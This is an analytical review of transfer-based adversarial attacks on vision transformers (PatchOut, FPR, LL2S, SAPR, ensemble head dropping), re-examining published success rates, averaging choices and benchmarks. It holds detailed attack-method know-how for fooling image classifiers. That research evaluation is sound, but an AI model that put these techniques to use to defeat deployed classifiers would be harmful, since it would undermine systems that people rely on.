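Wei, Chen and colleagues list the plain dual attack and a version with momentum as separate options in *PNA-PatchOut*, their code repository. Averaged over four surrogates, the plain version succeeds against transformers 58.7% of the time, and the paper gives 59.7% with momentum. It labels the second figure as coming from ViT-B/16 alone, but the momentum baseline printed beside it is the four-surrogate average. Under either reading, momentum adds about a point or less, as one would expect if the L2 term already had part of the same effect. On CNNs momentum adds at least 6 points, so the two are not interchangeable.

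*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* reports that momentum attacks from ViT-B/16 fool ordinary CNNs 29.0% of the time without PatchOut and 31.3% with it. That gain is close to PatchOut's gain on top of the basic attack, and far below its 8-point gain on top of the L2 term. If unused budget were the main limit on PatchOut, it should also gain much more on top of momentum than on top of the basic attack. Unused budget therefore explains at most part of these results, and why PatchOut and the L2 term combine so well on CNNs remains unclear.

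### Choosing patches by importance

A random draw can leave out the patches that matter most, and an attack with only ten steps has few chances to make up for it. Ming and colleagues therefore gave ATT a variant of PatchOut that they call self-paced.

Before the first step, the attack computes an importance map. It takes the features and gradients at the surrogate's second-to-last layer, multiplies them, and adds up the result over channels, much as Grad-CAM does to show which regions a classifier relies on. Each patch $i$ gets a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$ of $T$, the attack keeps the perturbation on that patch with probability

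$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}(1 - c_i)\right) - \beta$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much the attack drops overall. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The chance of keeping a patch then develops like this over ten steps:

| Patch importance | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
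| 0 (lowest) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

The early steps treat all patches nearly alike, and the later ones drop more and more of the unimportant patches. Because ATT uses momentum, the perturbation on a dropped patch still changes, but its direction comes from the gradients of earlier steps.

Ming and colleagues ran ATT with ordinary PatchOut and with the self-paced version. Against transformers, the self-paced version scored 3.2 points higher with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, 3.5 with PiT-B, 1.5 with CaiT-S/24 and 5.9 with Visformer-S. It also scored higher against both kinds of CNN with every surrogate, and across all twelve comparisons it averaged 3.6 points higher.

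Comparing both versions with ATT without any patch dropping shows how little random dropping does for an attack this strong. These are the points each version adds on CNNs:

| Surrogate | Ordinary CNNs, random | Ordinary CNNs, self-paced | Defended CNNs, random | Defended CNNs, self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| PiT-B | −0.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
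| Visformer-S | 2.2 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 9.2 |

The self-paced version is clearly better, but the reason could be the importance map, the schedule, or the number of patches dropped. Ming and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that their attack drops at least as many patches as PatchOut, but they mistakenly give PatchOut's number as 130. Wei and colleagues keep 130 patches and drop 66. If Ming and colleagues used the wrong number to choose their settings, the self-paced attack drops about twice as many patches as the original PatchOut. Testing a random mask with the same schedule and the same number of dropped patches would show how much the importance map helps.

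### Do the transformer averages include the surrogate?

The table above leaves out transformer targets because it isn't clear whether all the published averages for them exclude the surrogate.

ATT's own averages probably exclude the surrogate. In its ablation, the run with none of the gradient changes scores 49.9% with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, which matches the momentum attack's average when the surrogate is excluded. For the other three surrogates, the two figures agree to within 0.3 points.

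The rows for competing attacks with PatchOut have a different source, as they match the TGR paper's figures to the decimal. That paper's component ablation includes the surrogate in its averages. If its PatchOut table does too, the rivals' figures are inflated and Ming and colleagues understated their own attack's lead. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, TGR with PatchOut would drop from 76.0% to 72.6% when the surrogate is excluded, and ATT's lead over it would grow from 4.3 to 7.7 points.

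With the surrogate included, ATT without patch dropping averages 80.3% from ViT-B/16 and 87.6% from PiT-B, nearly identical to the published figures with self-paced dropping, 80.3% and 87.7%. If the published figures also include the surrogate, then self-paced dropping added almost nothing to attacks from these two models on transformers, and the comparison with TGR needs no correction. The ablation's baseline makes it less likely that they do, but the paper's tables can't rule it out.

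### What PatchOut adds to TGR

The same question affects how much PatchOut helps TGR. Setting the 76.0% beside TGR's average without the surrogate, 69.8%, suggests a gain of 6.2 points from ViT-B/16. Most of that would come from the change in averaging. Removing the surrogate from both sides, and assuming that the attack always fools it, leaves these gains in percentage points:

| Surrogate | Other transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Defended CNNs |
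|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| PiT-B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Visformer-S | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The transformer column is less certain than the others because the TGR paper doesn't say whether its PatchOut averages include the surrogate. If they do, PatchOut lowers plain momentum's success on transformers by 3.5 points when CaiT-S/24 is the surrogate, while slightly raising it on CNNs, which is odd but possible. If the averages exclude the surrogate, PatchOut adds between 3.6 and 7.7 points to TGR on transformers.

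On ordinary CNNs, where the averaging isn't in doubt, PatchOut adds 3.4 points to TGR, 2.0 to plain momentum and 5.3 to PNA, averaged over the four surrogates. It adds almost no computation because each step still needs only one gradient, so even a gain of 2 or 3 points is worth having.

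## What happens when attention heads and maps are disturbed on the forward pass?

PatchOut varies the surrogate's input image at each step, but other attacks vary the surrogate itself. During the forward pass, they drop attention heads, multiply attention maps by random numbers or shuffle tokens, drawing new random numbers at every step.

Over ten steps, the momentum attack's running total combines gradients from ten slightly different models. Changes to the image that help against only one of them tend to cancel out, so the total mainly reflects changes that help against most of them. An earlier attack, Ghost Networks, used dropout in the same way on convolutional surrogates.

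The altered models are useful only if they still recognise images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Sword of Damocles in ViTs*, found that a ViT's ImageNet accuracy barely changes when they randomly remove up to half of its patch tokens or attention weights. Accuracy also stays high when they remove 30 to 50% of the heads or of the MLPs' hidden units. But the altered models all share one set of weights, so they are probably more alike than separately trained models, and an attack can still overfit to what they have in common.

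### Dropping whole attention layers

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues tried the simplest disturbance, randomly dropping the attention layers of some of the surrogate's blocks during the momentum attack. The network still runs because skip connections carry the tokens past the dropped layers. On average over five runs and 13 target models, dropping a few layers improved transfer over the ordinary attack, but dropping many lowered it.

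Ren and colleagues conclude that some attention layers are redundant and cause overfitting. The gain could also come from randomly choosing which layers to drop. Dropping the same layers at every step would separate the two explanations.

### A second softmax

Their own attack, Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR), keeps the attention layers and changes what they compute. Its first part, Attention Map Diversification (AMD), multiplies each entry of the attention map $A$ by a random number and applies the softmax again:

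$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M), \qquad M_{ij} \sim U(1-d,\, 1+d)$$

The diversity factor $d$ is 25 for ViT-B/16, so the random numbers lie between −24 and 26. AMD changes the maps in only five of the 12 blocks (the first, second, fifth, tenth and twelfth).

Ren and colleagues say that AMD also weakens the gradient through the attention map, similar to Pay No Attention, which cuts that gradient. They say a large $d$ produces extreme values, which the softmax pushes towards 0 or 1. The derivative of a softmax output with respect to its own input is $A'_n(1 - A'_n)$, which approaches zero as $A'_n$ approaches 0 or 1.

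But $A$ has already been through one softmax, so its entries are small. Whether the products become extreme depends on how concentrated the attention is.

### One row of 197 tokens

Suppose first that a token spreads its attention equally, giving each of the 197 tokens a weight of 1/197, or 0.0051. Multiplying these weights by numbers between −24 and 26 gives products between −0.12 and 0.13, which the softmax turns into weights between 0.0045 and 0.0057. All the weights therefore stay close to 0. Even with $d = 1{,}000$, the largest weight in this row would be about 0.05.

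The gradient shrinks anyway. If $h_n$ is the gradient at the new weight $A'_n$, the gradient at the original weight is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial A_n} = M_n A'_n \left( h_n - \sum_m A'_m h_m \right)$$

Without AMD it would be $h_n$. In the equal row, the factor $M_n A'_n$ has an average size of 0.064 and never exceeds 0.15. It is small because the 197 weights sum to 1. It is also negative for 48% of the tokens, so much of what remains of the attention gradient is noise.

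In this row, larger random numbers make the gradient stronger. With the second softmax but no random numbers ($M_n = 1$ everywhere), the factor would be 0.005, less than a tenth of its average size at $d = 25$. The second softmax causes the shrinkage, and the random numbers partly reverse it.

Now suppose that one token gets 90% of the attention and the other 196 share the rest equally. The outcome depends mostly on the random number that the dominant token draws:

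| Random number | Dominant token's new weight | Derivative of new weight with respect to old (size) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0000006 | 0.000006 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.999997 | 0.00006 |

The explanation works much better here. In 30% of draws, the dominant token's weight ends up above 0.99, so the whole row saturates and almost no gradient gets through. In 50%, its weight ends up below 0.01 and the other 196 tokens share the attention almost equally, so they behave like the equal row. In the remaining 20%, the gradient at the dominant token can survive or even grow.

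AMD weakens the attention gradient, but saturation is the reason only in concentrated rows. AMD also changes the forward pass more than the word "diversification" suggests. Rows with spread-out attention, and often concentrated rows too, become nearly plain averages over all tokens.

### Is the weaker gradient what helps?

An experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that the missing attention gradient accounts for only part of AMD's gain. They restricted several attacks to the same five blocks of ViT-B/16. Plain momentum had an average success rate of 50.9%. Pay No Attention, which removes the attention gradient completely, raised it to 60.6%, and AMD raised it to 80.3%. If the effects simply add up, the missing gradient explains at most a third of AMD's gain, and the rest comes from the altered forward pass.

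Ren and colleagues make a similar point: the forward change is the key, and weaker gradients and transfer aren't linearly related. Their results don't show whether the randomness or the flattening of the maps matters more. A simple test would be to replace the five blocks' maps with equal weights, using no random numbers.

### Remembering earlier token embeddings

The second part of FPR, Momentum Token Embedding (MTE), mixes the output of every attention layer and MLP with its outputs at earlier attack steps:

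$$\hat{E}_t = \eta \cdot \hat{E}_{t-1} + s \cdot E_t$$

Here $E_t$ is the module's output at step $t$, $\hat{E}_t$ is what the network uses instead, and $\hat{E}_0 = 0$. For ViT-B/16, $\eta$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.8. The current output therefore has a weight of 0.8, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.072.

These weights do not add up to 1, so MTE also rescales the modules' outputs. If a module's output stayed the same throughout the attack, the network would use 0.8 times that output at the first step, and the multiplier would approach 1.14 in later steps. MTE itself uses no random numbers. Ren and colleagues argue that the image follows an inaccurate path during the attack and that averaging over earlier steps makes the embeddings more reliable.

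MTE may also help by acting as a mild form of the Skip Gradient Method. If the code treats the earlier outputs as constants and changes each module's output before the skip connection, the gradient through each module is multiplied by 0.8, while the gradient through the skip connection keeps its full strength. A gradient that passes through all 24 modules of ViT-B/16 would then shrink by a factor of about 200. Ren and colleagues briefly compare MTE to the Skip Gradient Method, but their ablation doesn't separate the effect of the memory from that of the scaling.

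### What each part gains

The table gives average success rates, in percent, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. Every attack includes momentum, and the transformer average excludes the surrogate.

| Attack | Six other transformers | Six CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| Attention dropout | 55.8 | 58.9 |
| TGR | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| MTE | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| AMD | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| FPR (AMD and MTE) | 84.7 | 83.8 |

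Dropping attention gains 4.2 points on transformers and 8.7 on CNNs, while AMD gains about 30 and 28. Ren and colleagues say dropout destroys too much information. The comparison is a little unfair to dropout because they applied it in the five blocks that suit AMD, but retuning would have to add about 20 points to close the gap.

The gains from AMD and MTE overlap heavily. Each method gains at least 26 points alone, but together they gain about 33. Although they change different things, both weaken gradients inside the modules if MTE works as described above, which may explain the overlap.

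AMD's success depends heavily on which blocks the attacker applies it to. In all 12 blocks, it succeeds only 34.1% of the time against transformers and 47.0% against CNNs, which is worse than leaving the maps unchanged. TGR and MTE, by contrast, do much better in all blocks than in the five chosen ones. AMD may fail when applied to all blocks because it flattens every map, and patches exchange information only in the attention layers.

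A bad choice of five blocks is also harmful. FPR with randomly chosen blocks reaches 67.7% on transformers and 70.7% on CNNs, about 10 points less than MTE without AMD. Leaving one block out of a well-chosen set matters less. The largest loss, from leaving out the second block, is 2.8 points on transformers and 4.1 on CNNs.

To find good blocks, Ren and colleagues suggest starting with the first block, taking one every three to five blocks, and then trying the neighbours of each chosen block. They tuned the blocks and the other settings separately for each surrogate.

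Averaged over transformers and CNNs together, FPR beats the best of the three competing transformer-specific methods tested by 7.0 points with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, 2.8 with CaiT-S, 6.3 with PiT-T (the smallest PiT) and 3.0 with DeiT-B.

Adding a generic method to FPR doesn't always help. Variance tuning with FPR reaches 84.0% on transformers and 81.7% on CNNs, slightly less than FPR alone. The structure-invariant attack, which applies different transformations to different parts of the image, raises FPR's rate on CNNs from 83.8% to 90.4% but adds only 1.9 points on transformers. Both combinations compute gradients for five altered copies at every step.

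### Forward Propagation Refinement in a rival's tests

Liu and colleagues included FPR among the baselines for their own attack and got much lower scores. Four targets appear in both papers (VGG-16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T), and both use ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. The averages over these four, in percent, are:

| Attack | Ren and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 48.7 | 49.0 |
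| TGR | 73.7 | 67.0 |
| FPR | 81.9 | 63.6 |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, FPR gains less than half as much over momentum as its inventors report, and it falls behind TGR. The momentum scores are nearly identical in the two sets of tests, so the images and target models can't explain the 18-point gap in FPR's scores.

They don't comment on the difference. AMD works badly in the wrong blocks, so a settings error could explain the low score. If so, the score reflects how sensitive the method is to its settings, not how well it works when set up correctly.

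### Putting redundancy to work

Liu and colleagues start from the finding that a ViT can do without many of its parts, and they use the spare computation to make the surrogate more varied. A version of the study appeared at NeurIPS as *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. The attack, which the benchmark by Wang and colleagues calls LL2S, draws on five operations.

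The first is attention sparsity, which randomly drops a share $r$ of the attention scores. The printed formula multiplies the dropped scores by zero before the softmax. This doesn't remove the connections, because a score of zero still gets some weight.

For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. "Dropping" the third score changes it from −2 to 0 and raises its weight to 0.11. The operation therefore resembles the flattening in AMD, because it pulls scores towards a common value instead of making attention sparse. As $r$ increased from 0.1 to 0.9, success on the surrogate fell steadily, while success on other models rose and then fell, with a peak that depended on the target.

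The second operation exchanges attention maps between heads. Each head keeps its own values but may combine them using another head's map. Liu and colleagues reason that many heads look at similar regions, so the exchange does limited damage. They varied the chance of shuffling a layer's heads and the share of heads shuffled in that layer. More shuffling generally helped, but exchanging all heads in half of the layers was too much.

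The third operation adds tokens from the clean image to the sequence at each block. It worked best when the sampling ratio was between about 0.3 and 0.5. Like PatchOut, it requires the perturbation to work alongside unaltered parts of the image, but it adds the clean tokens without replacing any others.

The fourth, called ghost experts, runs an MLP several times with different random units switched off and averages the results. Adding experts helped up to five, the most tested, and a drop rate of 0.3 worked best.

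For these four operations, Liu and colleagues give curves without printed values.

### Robust tokens

The fifth operation comes with numbers. It appends extra tokens to the sequence and trains them to make the surrogate harder to fool, leaving the network's weights unchanged:

$$\min_{z_r} \max_{\delta} J(f(x+\delta;\, z_r),\, y)$$

The attack then works against this hardened surrogate. "Dynamic" tokens are trained anew for each image, and "global" tokens are trained once on a small set of images. The average success rates, in percent, include the surrogate itself:

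| Extra tokens | Dynamic | Global |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (momentum only) | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| 1 | 52.9 | 28.5 |
| 10 | 58.5 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 62.7 | 27.0 |
| 100 | 63.3 | 50.6 |
| 200 | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| 400 | 68.3 | 69.8 |

With 400 tokens, the dynamic version gains 14.2 points and the global version gains 15.7. With 10 global tokens, the success rate drops by 32 points. Liu and colleagues don't explain why so few tokens lower the success rate this much when 200 or more raise it.

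It is also unclear how much the training matters, because hundreds of extra tokens change every attention map even if their content is random. A run with 400 untrained tokens would show whether the gain comes from hardening the surrogate or just from disturbing it.

### How the operations are chosen

At every step, the full attack samples a few operations for each block. It draws them from a table with one row per block and one column per operation, where each entry gives the probability of using that operation in that block. It then updates the table with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes choices more likely when a high reward follows them.

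In the formula, the reward is the surrogate's own loss on the altered image, so the table learns which operations help to fool the surrogate. That is an odd way to look for transfer, since ordinary attacks already fool their surrogates nearly every time and then fail on other models. A fixed table with equal probabilities would be a good comparison, because the gain may come mostly from the variety of operations rather than from learning.

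The overall results are strong. Liu and colleagues include the surrogate in some of their averages but not others, so the table below recomputes them all without it. PGN is a generic attack that looks for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the image have little effect.

| Surrogate | Momentum | TGR | FPR | PGN | LL2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 47.9 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 74.9 | 85.0 |
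| PiT-B | 44.6 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 87.4 |
| Swin-T | 34.4 | – | – | 83.3 | 88.9 |

LL2S gains 37 points over momentum with ViT-B/16 and more with the other two models. PGN, which uses nothing specific to transformers, comes second with all three and is well ahead of TGR and FPR.

LL2S's reported lead over FPR is probably too large. On the four targets both papers share, LL2S averages 86.6%, which is 23 points above FPR as Liu and colleagues ran it, but only about 5 points above the FPR scores that Ren and colleagues report.

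Liu and colleagues didn't remove the operations from the full attack one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes to its gain. They also don't report running time or total computation, though the architecture allows a rough estimate. Adding 400 tokens to the 197 in ViT-B/16 multiplies the computation in each block by about 3.3. Running an MLP three times, which is the average if the attack draws between one and five experts, multiplies the block's computation by about 2.3. Training dynamic tokens for every image adds more. Ten steps of LL2S can therefore take several times as much computation as ten steps of plain momentum, so comparing the two at equal numbers of steps favours LL2S.

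### Head dropping in an ensemble

An attacker with several surrogates can use them to test random changes on one another. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* by Cao, Lu and colleagues does this with four surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, a distilled DeiT-B and Visformer-S. It makes three altered versions of each:

- Multi-head dropping gives every head a random number between 0 and 1 and switches the head off if the number is below a threshold $\tau$. The head's attention map becomes all zeros, so it contributes nothing.
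- Attention score scaling multiplies every entry of a map by a random factor between $s - \xi$ and $s + \xi$. Unlike AMD, it has no second softmax, so the rows no longer have to sum to 1.
- MLP feature mixing shuffles an MLP's output and blends it with the original, giving the shuffled part a weight of $\rho$.

ViT-B/16 has 144 heads, so a threshold of 0.25 would switch off 36 of them on average, a different set each time.

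Cao and colleagues choose the parameters with Bayesian optimisation, in which the results of earlier trials guide the next one. To test a threshold for ViT-B/16, for example, they run the momentum attack on the altered ViT-B/16 and measure how often the resulting images fool the other three surrogates. They allow 50 trials for each search, and 12 searches cover all surrogates and types of change. The trial images come from a separate set of 4,000.

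This is better than rewarding success on the surrogate itself, because it measures transfer directly. It also leaves the final target models out of the tuning. But it needs several surrogates, and settings that transfer well among these transformers may not be the best for CNNs.

Two additions have nothing to do with altering the models. Reweighting gives surrogates with a lower loss more influence, since otherwise the easiest one to fool dominates the gradient. Larger steps move each pixel by 4.8 instead of 1.6. The ablation averages over four base attacks:

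| Additions to a plain ensemble attack | Transformers (%) | CNNs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| Larger steps | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| Reweighting and larger steps | 89.2 | 66.9 |
| Altered models | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| All three | 98.4 | 88.3 |

Larger steps alone, with no change to any model, gain about 17 points in both the transformer and CNN columns. Adding the altered models to the other two components gains another 9 points on transformers and 21 on CNNs. The CNN column includes three defended networks and a hybrid with transformer blocks.

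One of the eight transformer targets, an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, makes these differences look smaller than they are. Every attack in the main tests fools it between 97.4% and 98.0% of the time, so it isn't useful for comparing them. These high rates suggest a fault in the target's set-up, because a model trained to resist attacks should not fail this often against a plain ensemble attack.

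Each step of the full attack runs 12 altered models twice, while the plain ensemble runs four models once. This is six times as much computation, and Cao and colleagues measured 2,670 seconds for the full attack and 395 for the ensemble. Choosing the parameters took another 2,395 seconds, but an attacker has to do that only once for a given set of surrogates.

Evidence from Cao and colleagues and from LL2S supports a benefit from disturbing heads, but both show it only in charts, without printing its size. Cao and colleagues find that dropping heads improves on the plain ensemble by itself, as does each of their other two changes. Leaving out MLP feature mixing hurts most, which they suggest is because the other two changes both act on attention, so removing the only change to the MLPs reduces variety the most. LL2S exchanges heads instead of dropping them. The closest printed figures are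 the gains of 4.2 and 8.7 points in the FPR ablation from attention dropout, which removes attention at the level of whole maps.

### Shuffling the tokens

An older attack, Self-Attention Patches Restructure (SAPR), shuffles the tokens before they enter an attention layer (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2022, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches*). At each forward pass, it draws a random number for every attention layer and shuffles that layer's input if the number is at or below a threshold.

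Zhou and colleagues say that shuffling breaks the connections between patches and gives the attention map more diverse ones. In a standard ViT it does neither. Write the shuffle as a matrix $\Pi$ that reorders the rows of $Z$. The layer computes its queries, keys and values from the shuffled tokens, so

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(\Pi q)(\Pi k)^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\Pi v = \Pi A \Pi^\top \Pi v = \Pi A v$$

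Every token attends to the others as before, and the layer produces the same outputs in a different order. The position embeddings don't prevent this, because the model has already added them to the tokens, so they move with the tokens.

SAPR's shuffling takes effect at the skip connection, which carries the tokens in their original order, so each token receives the update that the attention layer computed for another. For example, a patch of sky may get the update computed for a dog's ear. This mismatch could still make the attack less dependent on one surrogate. In Swin, shuffling can also change the attention maps, because Swin restricts attention to local windows and uses relative positions inside the layer.

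Zhou and colleagues don't make clear how many layers the attack shuffles. They call the threshold a probability and set it to 0.15 for ViT-B/16, which would shuffle fewer than two of the 12 layers on average. But they also say that the random numbers follow a standard normal distribution, in which case 56% of the draws would fall below the threshold and the attack would shuffle nearly seven layers on average. The first reading fits the word "probability" better.

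They tested SAPR on 1,000 images with the usual budget but 50 steps. Averaged over nine targets, which include transformers, CNNs and MLP-based models, the success rates in percent were:

| Surrogate | Momentum | Momentum + SAPR |
|---|---|---|
| T2T-ViT-24 | 24.1 | 43.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | 27.3 | 53.1 |
| Swin-L | 10.0 | 22.1 |

SAPR gains 12 to 26 points. It also helps when the base attack is input diversity or a scale-invariant attack that averages over the image and progressively darker copies of it.

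The starting scores are very low, though. From ViT-B/16, plain momentum fools VGG-16 only 22.2% of the time in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, compared with 57.2% in those by Ren and colleagues. One reason is that Zhou and colleagues use only images that their models classify correctly. Another may be their use of 50 steps, since iterative attacks tend to overfit more as the number of steps grows. Random shuffling could reduce this overfitting, so SAPR might gain less with the usual ten steps.

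Whether SAPR does better than the self-ensemble, which attacks the class token of every block, depends on the surrogate. Against VGG-16, SAPR does better from T2T, DeiT and Swin surrogates but worse from the original ViT models. Zhou and colleagues report that SAPR alone beats the self-ensemble by 9.7 points on average, and that combining the two methods beats it by 19.4 points.

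## Which gains hold against convolutional networks?

Token shuffling beat the self-ensemble on VGG-16 with some surrogates but not others. The surrogate matters just as much for other methods when the target is a CNN, so a fair comparison has to use the same surrogate for every method.

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* ran five attacks from four surrogates on the same images and targets. Ming and colleagues reprinted those results beside their own for ATT. These are average success rates, in percent, on four ordinary CNNs (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152):

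| Attack | ViT-B/16 | PiT-B | CaiT-S/24 | Visformer-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 29.0 | 32.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| Skip Gradient Method | 27.8 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 37.4 |
| Variance tuning | 41.3 | 44.2 | 52.4 | 52.1 |
| PNA | 38.8 | 54.6 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| TGR | 42.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| ATT without patch dropping | 49.8 | 75.3 | 68.2 | 77.1 |

Against convolutional networks, PNA, TGR and ATT each beat plain momentum by at least 8 points with every surrogate, so their gains extend beyond transformer targets.

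Variance tuning is harder to beat. TGR beats it by 24 points with PiT-B as the source model and by 10 with Visformer-S, but by less than 2 with ViT-B/16 and CaiT-S/24. PNA beats variance tuning by 10 points with PiT-B, is level with it for CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S, and falls behind it for ViT-B/16. Only ATT clearly beats it with all four source models, by between 8 and 31 points.

PiT-B and Visformer-S both borrow from CNN design, which might explain why TGR does so well with them as surrogates. But PNA does no better than variance tuning on Visformer-S, and four surrogates are too few to establish a pattern.

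The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, switching from plain momentum to ATT gains 21 points. Then replacing ViT-B/16 with PiT-B gains another 25. ViT-B/16 is the worst of the four surrogates for every attack in the table, although papers use it most often for their ablations.

### What do variance tuning's extra gradients buy?

TGR computes one gradient per step, while variance tuning computes about 20 more at nearby points. TGR could also use extra gradients, for example by averaging them over noisy copies of the image. If both methods computed the same number of gradients, TGR's lead in attacks from ViT-B/16 would probably be larger than 1.4 points.

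Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, compared variance tuning with a baseline that adds random noise to the image and averages the gradients, using the same number of gradients per step. The baseline did better on average over ten surrogates. Most of variance tuning's benefit may therefore come from the averaging, and its variance correction may add nothing.

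Results for variance tuning also suggest that the number of gradients computed per step matters. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* runs variance tuning with only five copies per step. From ViT-B/16, variance tuning succeeds against six CNNs 57.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for momentum and 76.2% for TGR, so its gain over momentum is about a quarter of TGR's. In the TGR paper, which uses the usual number of copies, its gain is 90% of TGR's. The two papers also use different target models, which may explain part of the difference.

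Comparing attacks at equal computation is a fair way to decide which idea explains a gain, but it is less useful for judging which attack is the most dangerous, because a real attacker may not care about equal computation. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AFA, a generic attack that computes 80 gradients per step. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, it takes about five seconds on average on a consumer graphics card. That is very little time for someone who wants to fool a classifier with a handful of images.

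### The 2026 benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the most recent large comparison. It runs the transformer-specific attacks from a ViT, with these average success rates in percent:

| Attack | Four ordinary CNNs | PiT, Visformer and Swin |
|---|---|---|
| ATA | 51.1 | 12.5 |
| FDAP | 53.7 | 46.4 |
| PNA with PatchOut | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| SAPR (token shuffling) | 63.0 | 62.8 |
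| VDC | 63.9 | 68.7 |
| TGR | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Refined self-ensemble | 69.2 | 53.1 |
| ATT | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| FPR | 73.1 | 64.2 |
| LL2S | 84.3 | 85.8 |

LL2S, which combines five random disturbances of the surrogate, leads by more than 10 points on both CNNs and transformers. The order of the other attacks depends on the target. The refined self-ensemble, which uses its own trained surrogate, is level with TGR on CNNs but 15 points behind it on transformers. FPR is 3 points ahead of ATT on CNNs but 11 points behind it on transformers.

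An average over four CNNs can also hide large differences between them. ATA, an attack that targets uncertain attention and sensitive token embeddings, fools VGG-16 87.0% of the time but ResNet-50 only 24.6%. ResNet-50 is the hardest of the four CNNs to fool for all ten attacks, so a benchmark with more networks like it would give lower averages. ATA's rate on Swin is 8.4%, which may be little more than Swin's error rate on clean images.

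The benchmark runs no generic attack from the ViT, so its results rank the transformer-specific attacks against each other but don't show how much any of them improves on a generic attack. The ViT-B/16 results in the first table suggest that a ViT is also a difficult surrogate for attacking CNNs.

### Do the published leads hold up in the benchmark?

Authors usually test a new attack against older ones that they run themselves. The benchmark gives a second measurement of some of those leads. The table shows each attack's lead over TGR on ordinary CNNs, in percentage points, with a ViT as the surrogate:

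| Attack | Earlier paper | Lead there | Lead in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | TGR paper | −0.1 | −10.6 |
| ATT | Its own | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| FPR | Its own | 7.6 | 4.2 |

In the benchmark, ATT's lead over TGR almost disappears on CNNs but holds up better on transformers, at 6 points. Success rates there are higher overall, which leaves less room for differences, but there is still plenty of room above 70%. ATT's advantage against CNNs is therefore doubtful when the adversarial examples are made on ViT-B/16. Nobody has repeated the larger leads that Ming and colleagues report from CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S, which are about 14 and 15 points without patch dropping.

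FPR keeps a little over half of its lead on CNNs, but on transformers the 7-point lead reported in its own paper becomes a 4-point deficit. Its success against CNNs is therefore better supported than its success against transformers.

TGR's advantage over PNA with PatchOut is larger in later tests than in the original TGR paper. Ren and colleagues also ran both attacks from ViT-B/16, and TGR was 10.7 points ahead on CNNs, almost exactly the benchmark's figure. So TGR has the most consistent support among the older attacks.

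### Generic attacks from transformer surrogates

Several papers fill part of the gap left by the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran seven generic attacks from ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, six of them earlier methods. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on Inception-v3, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19:

| Attack | From ViT-B/16 | From Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | 75.0 | 61.8 |
| MuMoDIG | 76.6 | 64.8 |
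| NCS | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| FGSRA | 78.7 | 87.7 |
| RAP | 81.1 | 67.2 |
| PGN | 83.7 | 89.5 |
| AFA | 88.2 | 92.0 |

PGN and AFA, which search for flat regions of the loss, do best with either surrogate, ViT-B/16 or Swin-T. The other attacks' results depend heavily on the surrogate, as do those of the transformer-specific attacks. RAP ranks third with ViT-B/16 but fifth with Swin-T, where it is 22 points behind PGN.

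These rates aren't comparable with the 49.8% that ATT gets from ViT-B/16 in the first table, though they are far higher. GI-MI is the momentum attack with a better starting value for its running total. With ViT-B/16 as the source model, it fools Inception-v3 66.6% of the time in these tests, while plain momentum does so 31.7% of the time in the TGR paper. The better starting value can't explain a gap of 35 points, since it adds only 12 points on Inception-v3 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where the source model is a ResNet-50.

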